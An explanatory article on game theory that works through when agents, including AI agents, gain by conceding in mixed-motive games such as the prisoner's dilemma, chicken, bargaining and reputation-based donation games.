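# Cooperation and Concession Among AI Agents in Mixed-Motive Games

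## Mixed-motive games and what it means to concede

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The term "game" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player may be a person, a firm, a government or an autonomous agent, which is a computer program that selects its own actions in pursuit of an objective. Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor are in a mixed-motive game because both lose time if neither backs up, and each saves time if the other does. Two programs haggling over a price are also in one. In such games an agent can often help another only by giving up something itself, and the puzzle is when the agent benefits from doing so.

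In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) named these games and placed them between pure conflict and pure coordination. In his example, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they get off at the same station, it is pure coordination. In the mixed case, both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another. A game is mixed if the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways. The committee that awarded Schelling a share of the economics Nobel Prize (2005) highlighted his point that almost all decisions involving several people are mixed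 in this way.

Some work on AI safety uses the term more narrowly. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, applies it to games in which players who each act in their own interest end up with less in total than they could have had. That definition fits the prisoner's dilemma well but haggling badly, since any price the two sides agree on may be as good in total as any other. Schelling's wider sense covers both.

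### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can confess or stay silent. A version about trade shows the structure more plainly. Bill has a blue cap and prefers red, Rose has a red cap and prefers blue, and each would most like to have both. Each can keep their cap or give it away. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap caps than both keep their own.

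Giving the cap is "cooperating" and keeping it is "defecting". With the payoffs that researchers most often use, the game looks like this (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard letters: T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who cooperated throughout.

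Suppose Row is an immediate-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the action with the highest payoff in the present round and ignores later effects. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players choose, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do.

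Column faces the same payoffs and also defects. Each player earns 1, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating, and neither has reasoned incorrectly. A player that switched to cooperation on its own would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found in *CoopEval* (2026) that recent language models told to maximise their own points also defect when the game is played only once.

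One challenge to the dominance argument applies even in a single round. The argument treats the two choices as independent, and they may not be. If Column is an exact copy of Row, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, so cooperating looks better. If the copy is imperfect and the two players make the same choice with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 3*q* for a cooperator and 5(1 − *q*) + *q* for a defector. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 5/7, about 71 per cent. The usual rebuttal is that Row's choice does not *cause* Column's, so Row should take the extra points regardless. Philosophers remain split on this. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that the case is less far-fetched for software than for people, since two agents may run on the same underlying model. The dominance argument still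 holds for agents whose choices are independent.

### What counts as a concession

A concession is a choice that gives the agent less now, and another player more, than the agent's best reply would. The best reply is the action with the highest payoff for the agent, given what the other player does.

By this definition, cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is always a concession. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points (3 instead of 5), and its partner gains 3 (3 instead of 0). An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point (0 instead of 1), and its partner gains 4 (5 instead of 1). In both cases the partner gains more than the agent loses, so two players can both profit from exchanging concessions if they can find a way to ensure that both follow through.

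The public goods game extends this to groups. In the three-player version that Kundu and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues both use, each player holds one unit and may put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all three players share it equally, regardless of who contributed. Each player ends with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A lone contributor ends with 0.5, while the other two have 1.5. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the contributor, so contributing always leaves that player 0.5 worse off and each of the others 0.5 better off. Contributing is therefore a concession, but the agent cannot direct it to particular players. A free rider gains as much from it as a fellow contributor does, which makes it harder to reward only those who reciprocate.

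In the stag hunt, by contrast, players can cooperate without conceding anything, so "cooperation" is not a synonym for concession. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If the partner is hunting stag, joining in yields 4 instead of 3, so a hunter who cooperates gives up nothing. There are two equilibria (not counting random choice), one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The difficulty is being confident enough that the partner will hunt stag. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. Hunting stag alone while the partner hunts hare is not a concession either. The lone stag hunter loses 3,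 but the partner gains nothing from that loss because the partner's hare is worth 3 in any case.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the payoffs used by Kundu and colleagues, both drivers get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who yields alone ends up two points behind the other, and each would prefer that the other yield.

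Whether yielding is a concession in the exact sense depends on what the other driver is going to do. If the other driver would have swerved anyway, swerving lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other driver's by 1. Swerving is the best reply to a driver who is certain to go straight, because it gives the agent −1 instead of −10. The dividing line is a 10 per cent chance that the other driver goes straight, above which even an agent with no interest in the other driver's welfare should swerve.

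People ordinarily call all of this conceding, and so do some researchers. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests of language-model agents' social behaviour, includes a single round of chicken and records a "concession rate" for it, separate from the cooperation rate it records for the prisoner's dilemma. Separating the two is sensible, but a high concession rate in chicken could come from generosity or from self-interested calculation, and the rate alone does not distinguish them. Below, "submission" means giving way because the other side has left no better option.

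The last case is bargaining, in which two sides divide a surplus. Suppose, to adapt an example from Schelling, that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. The $4,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a sale. Any price between those two figures leaves both sides better off than no sale, but each dollar added to the price moves a dollar of the gain from the buyer to the seller. A buyer who raises an offer from $17,000 to $18,000 has given away $1,000 if the seller would have taken the lower price. If the seller would have walked away, the raise has saved a deal that leaves the buyer $2,000 better off, and it is not a concession under the exact definition.

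A bargainer seldom knows which of these it has just done, so work on automated negotiation measures a concession against the agent's own previous offer. *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) describes one such procedure, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied in 1994. Each agent opens with the offer that is best for itself, then concedes by offering the other side more utility, which leaves less for itself. According to *Reaching Unanimous Agreements Within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (2016), an agent's demand typically starts at the maximum and falls round by round towards the reservation value, the least the agent would accept.

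*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing language models, uses these games to model larger conflicts: the prisoner's dilemma for races to build more capable systems, chicken for brinkmanship, and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. The paper also notes that in chicken the total payoff is often the same whether both players swerve or only one does, as in the example above, where the total is 0 either way. Conceding to a driver who would have swerved therefore transfers payoff to that driver without raising the total, whereas conceding to a defector in the prisoner's dilemma raises the total from 2 to 5.

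### Why an agent might concede

The same move can have quite different reasons behind it, and the reasons matter because they determine when the conceding will stop.

An agent may concede now to influence how others treat it later. In direct reciprocity, it cooperates because its current partner will remember and respond in kind, so it loses this reason to cooperate once no later rounds remain. An agent may also concede to build a reputation. In one of the set-ups that Tewolde and colleagues tested, agents change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved before. The benefit of conceding then comes from third parties (indirect reciprocity), so the agent doesn't need to meet the same partner again, but it does need a record that others can read and are willing to act on.

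In bargaining, the return on a concession can come much sooner. Schelling writes that a bargain is struck when somebody makes "a final, sufficient concession", and the return is the deal itself. An agent that concedes to get a deal has no reason to concede past its reservation value, or to concede at all if it thinks the other side is about to concede.

Concern for the other player's payoff requires no return. It comes in more than one form, however, and the forms can disagree. Kundu and colleagues, who had a second language model sort the written reasoning of their test models into 17 kinds of justification, list the wish to raise everyone's combined payoff separately from the wish to keep payoffs equal. Against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma these pull in opposite directions. Cooperating raises the total from 2 to 5, and it also turns a 1–1 split into 0–5. (Sorting written reasoning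 is a reasonable way to get at motives that the moves do not reveal, but what a model writes down need not be what produced its choice.)

Submission to a threat looks like a concession from outside but has almost nothing in common with the other cases. Schelling's house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which the buyer loses $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000 for the house. Even a price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer a total of $22,000 for a house worth $20,000, so the buyer really will walk away from any price above $16,000. A seller who can see the bet, and would accept $16,000 if there were no alternative, does best to accept it. The buyer takes the whole surplus by destroying its own ability to pay more. Schelling adds that this works only if the seller has not committed itself first; if it has, there may be no sale.

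### Three kinds of agent

An immediate-utility maximiser that correctly predicts the other player never concedes in the exact sense, because it always makes the best reply and a concession is by definition something less. It can still get along with others. It will hunt stag with a partner it expects to hunt stag, and it will accept a poor price over no sale. In Chicken, it will also swerve for any driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel, so anyone who can commit credibly can easily exploit it.

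A prosocial agent is one whose own objective gives some weight to other players' payoffs. Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma and maximises its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting 5, so it cooperates only if *w* is above 2/3. An agent that values its partner's points at half its own will therefore give way to a defector and exploit a cooperator. Between two such agents, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a form of chicken. If *w* is above 2/3, cooperation dominates, and the agent cooperates even with partners who always defect.

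The long-run maximiser has the same selfish objective as the immediate-utility maximiser but also counts its utility in all future rounds. The two behave identically in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the long-run maximiser may concede now to gain more later, if another round is likely enough and the partner responds to the concession.

Counting future rounds is not enough, because an agent can be patient and still ignore its influence on others. Suppose an agent values next year's points as highly as today's and estimates from past play that its partner cooperates 60 per cent of the time. If it treats that rate as unaffected by its own choices, it expects 3.4 per round from defecting and 1.8 from cooperating, and adding up a thousand future rounds only multiplies defection's expected advantage by a thousand. But if the partner actually starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's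 previous move, an agent that always defects earns 14 over ten rounds (5 once, then 1 nine times), while one that always cooperates earns 30. The patient agent will not discover this by defecting, because after the first round it only sees its partner defect.

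## Theory: when repetition and reputation repay a concession

A long-run maximiser concedes only if the concession changes later rounds by enough to cover its cost. How much later play there is to change depends on δ, the probability that another round follows the present one. A match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 1/2, three at δ = 2/3 and ten at δ = 0.9. (The formulas below also hold for a game that never ends, if each player counts the next round's points at δ times the value of this round's.)

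### How likely another round has to be

Take first a partner that cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner earns R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in expectation. An agent that defects at the start earns T once. From then on its best reply is to keep defecting, which brings P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

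R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. Defecting gains the agent 2 points now and loses it 2 in each later round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent expects at least one later round, and at δ = 1/2 it expects exactly one.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It punishes defection but takes a penitent back, and this gives the agent an extra option. The agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and be back in mutual cooperation by the third. Over the first two rounds it gets T + δS instead of R + δR. The detour doesn't pay if

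δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 here. Tit-for-tat has to deter both permanent defection and the detour, so with these payoffs it needs δ to be at least 2/3. Forgiveness makes a partner cheaper to exploit. At δ = 0.6 a selfish agent should cooperate with a grim-trigger partner and take advantage of a tit-for-tat one.

Retaliation can also lower the retaliator's own payoff. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are at δ = 0.9 and one of them has just defected. If the injured player copies the defection, the two fall into alternation, and the injured player collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3 points in expectation. If it lets the defection pass, it collects 3 a round, worth 30. A player maximising its long-run payoff would let it pass, and a partner who foresees that has no reason to fear retaliation. Retaliating yields more only below δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat fails to deter the detour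 anyway. Grim trigger avoids this problem because, once both players expect permanent defection, defecting is each player's best reply. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if each player would want to carry out its threats whenever the occasion arose.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they analysed agents that adjust their behaviour to their own past rewards. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in their model because a partner facing it does not keep playing it. A patient partner comes to cooperate unconditionally, and an impatient one comes to defect unconditionally.

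Two players can also exchange concessions by taking turns. Row cooperates while Column defects, they swap roles in the next round, and both defect permanently if either departs from the pattern. The player whose turn it is to give way gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, 0 after that and so on, instead of 1 in every round. Giving way is worthwhile if 5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), which holds from δ = 1/4 upwards. Taking turns yields less than steady cooperation, but it can be an equilibrium in matches too short for steady cooperation to be one, because a player loses 1 point by conceding to a defector and 2 by conceding to a cooperator. Whoever gives way second does better, since the match may end before the other player returns the concession.

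### The folk theorem

The thresholds so far apply only to particular strategies. Under the folk theorem, which is more general, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players are patient enough and each gets more than its *minimax* value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player who defects never gets less than P.

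James Friedman proved a version of the folk theorem in which players respond to any deviation by playing the one-shot equilibrium forever. This threat supports any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended the result to any outcome that gives every player more than their minimax value, while keeping the threats credible. In their two-player proof, both players minimax each other for a set number of rounds after a deviation and then return to the agreed play. Three or more players may be unable to all minimax one another at once, so the strategies for those games also reward the players who carried out the punishment. Such rewards are possible only if payoffs can vary enough from one player to another. The extension adds nothing for the prisoner's dilemma,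 because mutual defection is both the one-shot equilibrium and the minimax outcome.

The theorem allows far more than fair cooperation. Suppose Row cooperates in every round while Column cooperates only in every second one, and both threaten permanent defection after any departure. Row averages 1.5 points and Column 4. This is an equilibrium once δ exceeds about 0.84, because Row's only alternative is 1 point a round. Row concedes constantly, gets less than half of what Column gets, and still has no better reply. (Extortionate strategies push a partner towards splits of this sort.)

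Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. If the partner is going to defect whatever happens, each concession loses a point and gains nothing, however long the match. In the prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, players always defect in equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 many other equilibria appear, but permanent defection is still one of them. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely. An agent deciding whether to concede still needs a belief about what its partner is doing, which the theorem doesn't provide.

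### A concession to an unknown partner

Suppose an agent meets a partner that plays tit-for-tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. The agent cannot tell which it faces until it sees a move. It chooses between playing tit-for-tat, which means opening with a concession, and defecting throughout. These are its expected totals, with the values for δ = 0.9:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
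|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 3/(1 − δ) = 30 | δ/(1 − δ) = 9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) = 14 | 1/(1 − δ) = 10 |

Conceding gains the agent 16 points against a tit-for-tat partner and loses it 1 point against a defector, because the agent receives S instead of P in the first round and defects from then on. If *p* is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, conceding has the higher expected payoff when 16*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* needs to exceed only 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

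For any δ above 1/2, the condition is *p* > (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 2/3, the totals against a tit-for-tat partner are 9 and 7, so the gain shrinks to 2 points and *p* has to exceed 1/3. At δ = 1/2, both totals are 6, so the concession gains nothing against tit-for-tat, still loses a point against a defector, and is never worthwhile. At δ = 0.99, *p* only has to exceed 1/197.

The threshold at δ = 0.9 is low because the agent stops conceding after one bad round. An agent that always cooperates gets the same 30 points from a tit-for-tat partner but 0 from a defector, 10 fewer than it would get by defecting. It therefore needs *p* to be above 10/26, or about 38 per cent, to do better than by always defecting.

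Tit-for-tat beats permanent defection once *p* passes 1/17, but a third plan can beat both. The agent defects in the first round. If its partner cooperates in that round, the partner must be playing tit-for-tat, so the agent cooperates from then on. It gets 0 in the second round, when the partner retaliates, and 3 a round afterwards. This plan delays the concession by one round and makes it only to a partner that will return it. At δ = 0.9 it earns 29.3 against tit-for-tat and 10 against a defector. That is better than permanent defection at any *p* above zero, and better than tit-for-tat when *p* is below 10/17, about 59 per cent.

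Waiting works only because the partner forgives. If the cooperative type plays grim trigger, an opening defection ends cooperation permanently, and the threshold for conceding at once returns to 1/17. Waiting also fails if both agents wait for the other to cooperate first, because each sees the other defect, takes it for a defector, and never cooperates.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

All of this assumes that players do what they intend and see what happened. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies it, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks both into mutual defection. If both players err equally often, each of the four combinations of moves occurs a quarter of the time in the long run. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3.

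When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, making those mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because stretches of cooperation and of retaliation both get longer and their shares of the game stay the same. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even when mistakes are arbitrarily rare, and that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation.

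The repaired strategy is generous tit-for-tat. It always cooperates after cooperation and, after a defection, still cooperates with some probability *g*. The question is how large *g* can be before partners start to defect on purpose. In a long match, where δ is close to 1, there are two temptations to deter:

- **Defecting always.** The partner gets 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it does not, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This stays at or below the 3 from cooperating if *g* ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.
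- **Defecting once and then returning to cooperation.** The partner gains 2 points now. In the next round it loses 3 if it meets retaliation, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. The expected loss covers the gain if *g* ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

The smaller figure is the limit, so with these payoffs a player can safely overlook at most one defection in three. EGTtools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, uses the minimum of the two expressions in its generous tit-for-tat. At *g* = 1/3, an accidental defection sets off two retaliatory ones on average before somebody forgives. Shorter matches leave less room for generosity. The second limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where plain tit-for-tat only just deters defection.

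"Without exploitation" here means only that a selfish partner gains nothing by defecting against a player who stays within the limit. A partner that doesn't respond to incentives may defect anyway and outscore the player. Against permanent defection, a player with *g* = 1/3 averages 0.67 points a round, while the defector averages 2.33. Plain tit-for-tat would get 1 point a round after the opening round.

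Another way to recover from mistakes is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its previous move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. When one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. A deliberate defector therefore gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, which makes the threshold (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both differences are 2 and the threshold is 1, so the punishment is slightly too weak to deter defection in any match that may end. The strategy deters defection better where mutual defection is worse relative to the temptation. Geng and colleagues found that both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift could be equilibria for their learners, but when patient agents made occasional random moves, grim trigger became unstable while win-stay, lose-shift survived.

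### A known last round

The argument for conceding also depends on the players being uncertain when the match will end. If both know that it has exactly 100 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 100, since nothing follows it. Both will therefore defect in that round whatever happens in round 99, so a concession in round 99 cannot lead to cooperation in round 100. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome for selfish players who know the length of the match, know each other to be selfish, and know that the other knows all this.

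In experiments, however, people tend to cooperate for much of a finite match. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish, fully rational players can do the same if one of them has a slight doubt about the other. In their main model, Column believes that Row is almost certainly selfish, but that there is a small probability *ε* that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

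If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, Column knows that Row is selfish, the backward reasoning applies, and both defect to the end. A selfish Row that defects on a cooperating Column therefore gets the temptation payoff once and the mutual defection payoff from then on. Column can try cooperating until Row defects. This earns Column the full reward in every remaining round if Row is the tit-for-tat player, and loses it at most one sucker's payoff if Row is selfish. Column's expected gain from trying thus grows with the number of rounds left, while its possible loss stays fixed. A selfish Row can earn almost as much as Column does by imitating tit-for-tat. With enough rounds left, that is worth more than a single temptation payoff, so Row imitates tit-for-tat and Column cannot learn from Row's moves whether Row is selfish.

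Kreps and colleagues also calculated how many rounds are enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their result implies that a selfish Row imitates tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than 6/*ε* + 2 rounds remain. If Column gives the tit-for-tat type a 1 per cent chance, that is 602 rounds, so in a match of 10,000 rounds Row would behave like a reciprocator for about the first 9,400. The number of rounds in which either player defects is capped at a level that depends on *ε* and the payoffs but not on the length of the match. For a match of 100 rounds, this calculation doesn't guarantee any cooperation from a 1 per cent doubt. The bound is loose, though, and the true figures are more favourable to cooperation. In one of the paper's own examples, the bound allows about ten rounds of defection, when defection should occur only in the last round.

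Cooperation can arise even when Column knows that Row is selfish, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because it benefits from doing so. Kreps and colleagues extend this to further layers of knowledge about knowledge. Cooperation lasts until near the end of the game as long as Row's selfishness isn't *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

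Other doubts have weaker effects. In a second model, each player thinks the other might enjoy cooperating with a cooperator. Long cooperation is then one of several equilibria, but if only one player has this doubt, both defect throughout. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also allows cooperation.

This prediction of cooperation depends on assuming that the unusual type plays tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that by changing which unusual type the players consider possible, and keeping its probability as small as one likes, a theorist can obtain any of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. A slight suspicion that the partner is a reciprocator produces cooperation, but suspecting some other type may lead to an unequal split. In bargaining, the same logic can support a reputation for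 never giving way. The choice of type therefore needs its own evidence, and there is some for people. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted their subjects' play well.

### Reputation among strangers

An agent that keeps meeting new partners has to rely on indirect reciprocity. Theorists usually study it in the *donation game*, in which a donor can give up *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. Helping is always a concession. If two players choose at the same time whether to help each other, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, P = 0 and S = −*c*, and the thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat both reduce to *c*/*b*.

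Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyzed selfish players in a version of the game where no pair meets twice and each player alternates between giving and receiving. If only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, everyone defects, however long the game. If everyone can see the full record, cooperation is an equilibrium when the weight on the next round is at least *c*/*b*, the same threshold as for a fixed partner. Players can sustain it by helping only those who have never refused to help. Truthful reports from recipients can replace direct observation. Both limits on repeated play also apply here. A known last round forces defection even when everyone can see the full record, and universal defection remains an equilibrium in the endless game with reports, because a bad reputation has no effect if nobody acts on it.

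The best-known model of such a record is image scoring. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. A player with strategy *k* helps anyone whose score is at least *k*. One simulation had 100 players, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. Each player took part in an average of 2.5 interactions per generation and then left offspring in proportion to its payoff. After 166 generations every player had *k* = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers. Players almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the result.

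Nowak and Sigmund also derived a condition for cooperation of this kind to resist defectors:

*q* > *c*/*b*,

where *q* is the probability that a player knows the score of the one it meets, *c* is the donor's cost and *b* is the recipient's benefit. The reasoning is easy to follow in a population where everyone helps unless they know the recipient has refused others. An agent that refuses to help saves *c*. When it next needs help itself, its donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and turns it away, at a loss of *b*. Helping pays if the expected loss *qb* is greater than *c*. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, more than a third of donors have to know the record.

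As well as being visible, the agent has to stay around long enough to need help. In the same model, the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and half of the donors informed, this threshold is five rounds. Geng and colleagues combine the two requirements for their learners in a single condition, γ*q* > *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight on the next round's reward. With the same cost and benefit, agents with γ = 0.9 need *q* above 0.37, and agents with γ = 0.5 need it above 0.67.

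Players' actions are harder to make visible in large groups. When about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, strategies that help newcomers made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Poor visibility can also give players a reason to concede more often. Some simulated players considered their own score as well as the recipient's, and could stop helping once their own was high enough. With perfect information, the most common strategy stopped helping as soon as its score rose above zero, because a better reputation brought no further benefit. When only some players saw each act, the most common strategy kept helping until its score reached 4.

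Reputation also repays a concession only if other players act on it. Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population whose members considered only their own score, not the recipient's. Cooperation fell below 0.1 per cent, because a good reputation brings no benefit among players who treat everyone alike. For the same reason, cooperation in their longer simulations rose and fell in cycles. Discriminating players displaced defectors. Unconditional helpers then spread by chance, since they do just as well as discriminators when there are no defectors to refuse. Once unconditional helpers were common, defectors could exploit them and return.

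### What a record has to contain

Image scoring has a flaw: it penalizes the players who make it work. A donor who refuses to help a known defector loses a point, just as it would for refusing a blameless stranger. Others may then refuse to help this donor, although it was only enforcing the rule. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that punishing in this way puts the discriminator at a disadvantage.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a criterion that shows why this is serious. A donor should help if the improvement in its chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of having one, exceeds *c*. When a donor's new reputation does not depend on its old one, and players help the good and refuse the bad, that value is exactly *b*, the benefit of being helped one more time. Under error-free image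 scoring, helping earns a donor a good reputation instead of a bad one, whoever the recipient is. If *b* is greater than *c*, a selfish donor should therefore help even known defectors, so nobody has an incentive to carry out the refusals on which the system depends.

The flaw does not show in a population of discriminators who never make mistakes, because nobody there has a bad score. When players can make mistakes, one accidental refusal gives a well-meaning player a bad score, those who then refuse to help that player get bad scores themselves, and bad scores spread. *A tale of two defectors* proves that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring once players make errors. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) likewise describes scoring as a rule that leads to a population of pure defectors.

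These findings are compatible with the condition *q* > *c*/*b*, which was derived from models where players could not stop punishing bad recipients. Nowak and Sigmund compared discriminators with defectors, while Geng and colleagues used learners that always refused bad recipients and chose only how to treat good ones. The condition is best read as a minimum requirement on visibility. A reputation system can meet it and still fail to sustain cooperation because it scores refusals badly.

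The remedy is to judge an act by its recipient as well. Under the rule of *standing*, which Robert Sugden proposed, everybody starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help somebody who has it. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, a donor who refuses a recipient without good standing keeps its own. By the criterion above, helping such a recipient then brings no improvement in reputation, so a selfish donor saves the cost and refuses. A stricter rule is *stern judging*, which Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found to emerge in simulations of competing groups. It gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient. The three rules assign these reputations to the donor (for standing, the table gives its simplest form):

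| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for workable rules. They let the judgment of a donor depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act, which makes eight cases to judge as good or bad. A player's action could depend on both reputations, which adds four more cases and gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations in total. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), eight of these combinations sustain cooperation against every alternative way of acting. Theorists call them the *leading eight*, and they include simple standing and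 stern judging.

All eight share a core that Glynatsi and colleagues describe in four principles: good players help each other and keep their good reputations, a player who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad, a good player may refuse to help a bad one without harming its own reputation, and a bad player can recover by helping a good one. Under the last principle, a concession can also serve as an apology. A player whose reputation has suffered, perhaps by accident, can restore it by giving up *c*.

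The eight rules differ on concessions to defectors. A good player who helps a bad one keeps its good reputation under four of them and loses it under the other four, including stern judging. When two bad players meet, the donor should help under two of the rules, because this restores its reputation, and refuse under the other six. An agent that cooperates with everyone would therefore make needless concessions in some communities and lose its good reputation in others.

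When every act is visible, the leading eight require no more patience than repeated play with a fixed partner. Geng and colleagues found that all eight were stable among their learners if γ > *c*/*b*. However, the leading eight require more information. An observer using image scoring only needs to know whether the donor helped. An observer using standing also needs to know the recipient's reputation at the time, and some of the eight rules require the donor's earlier reputation as well.

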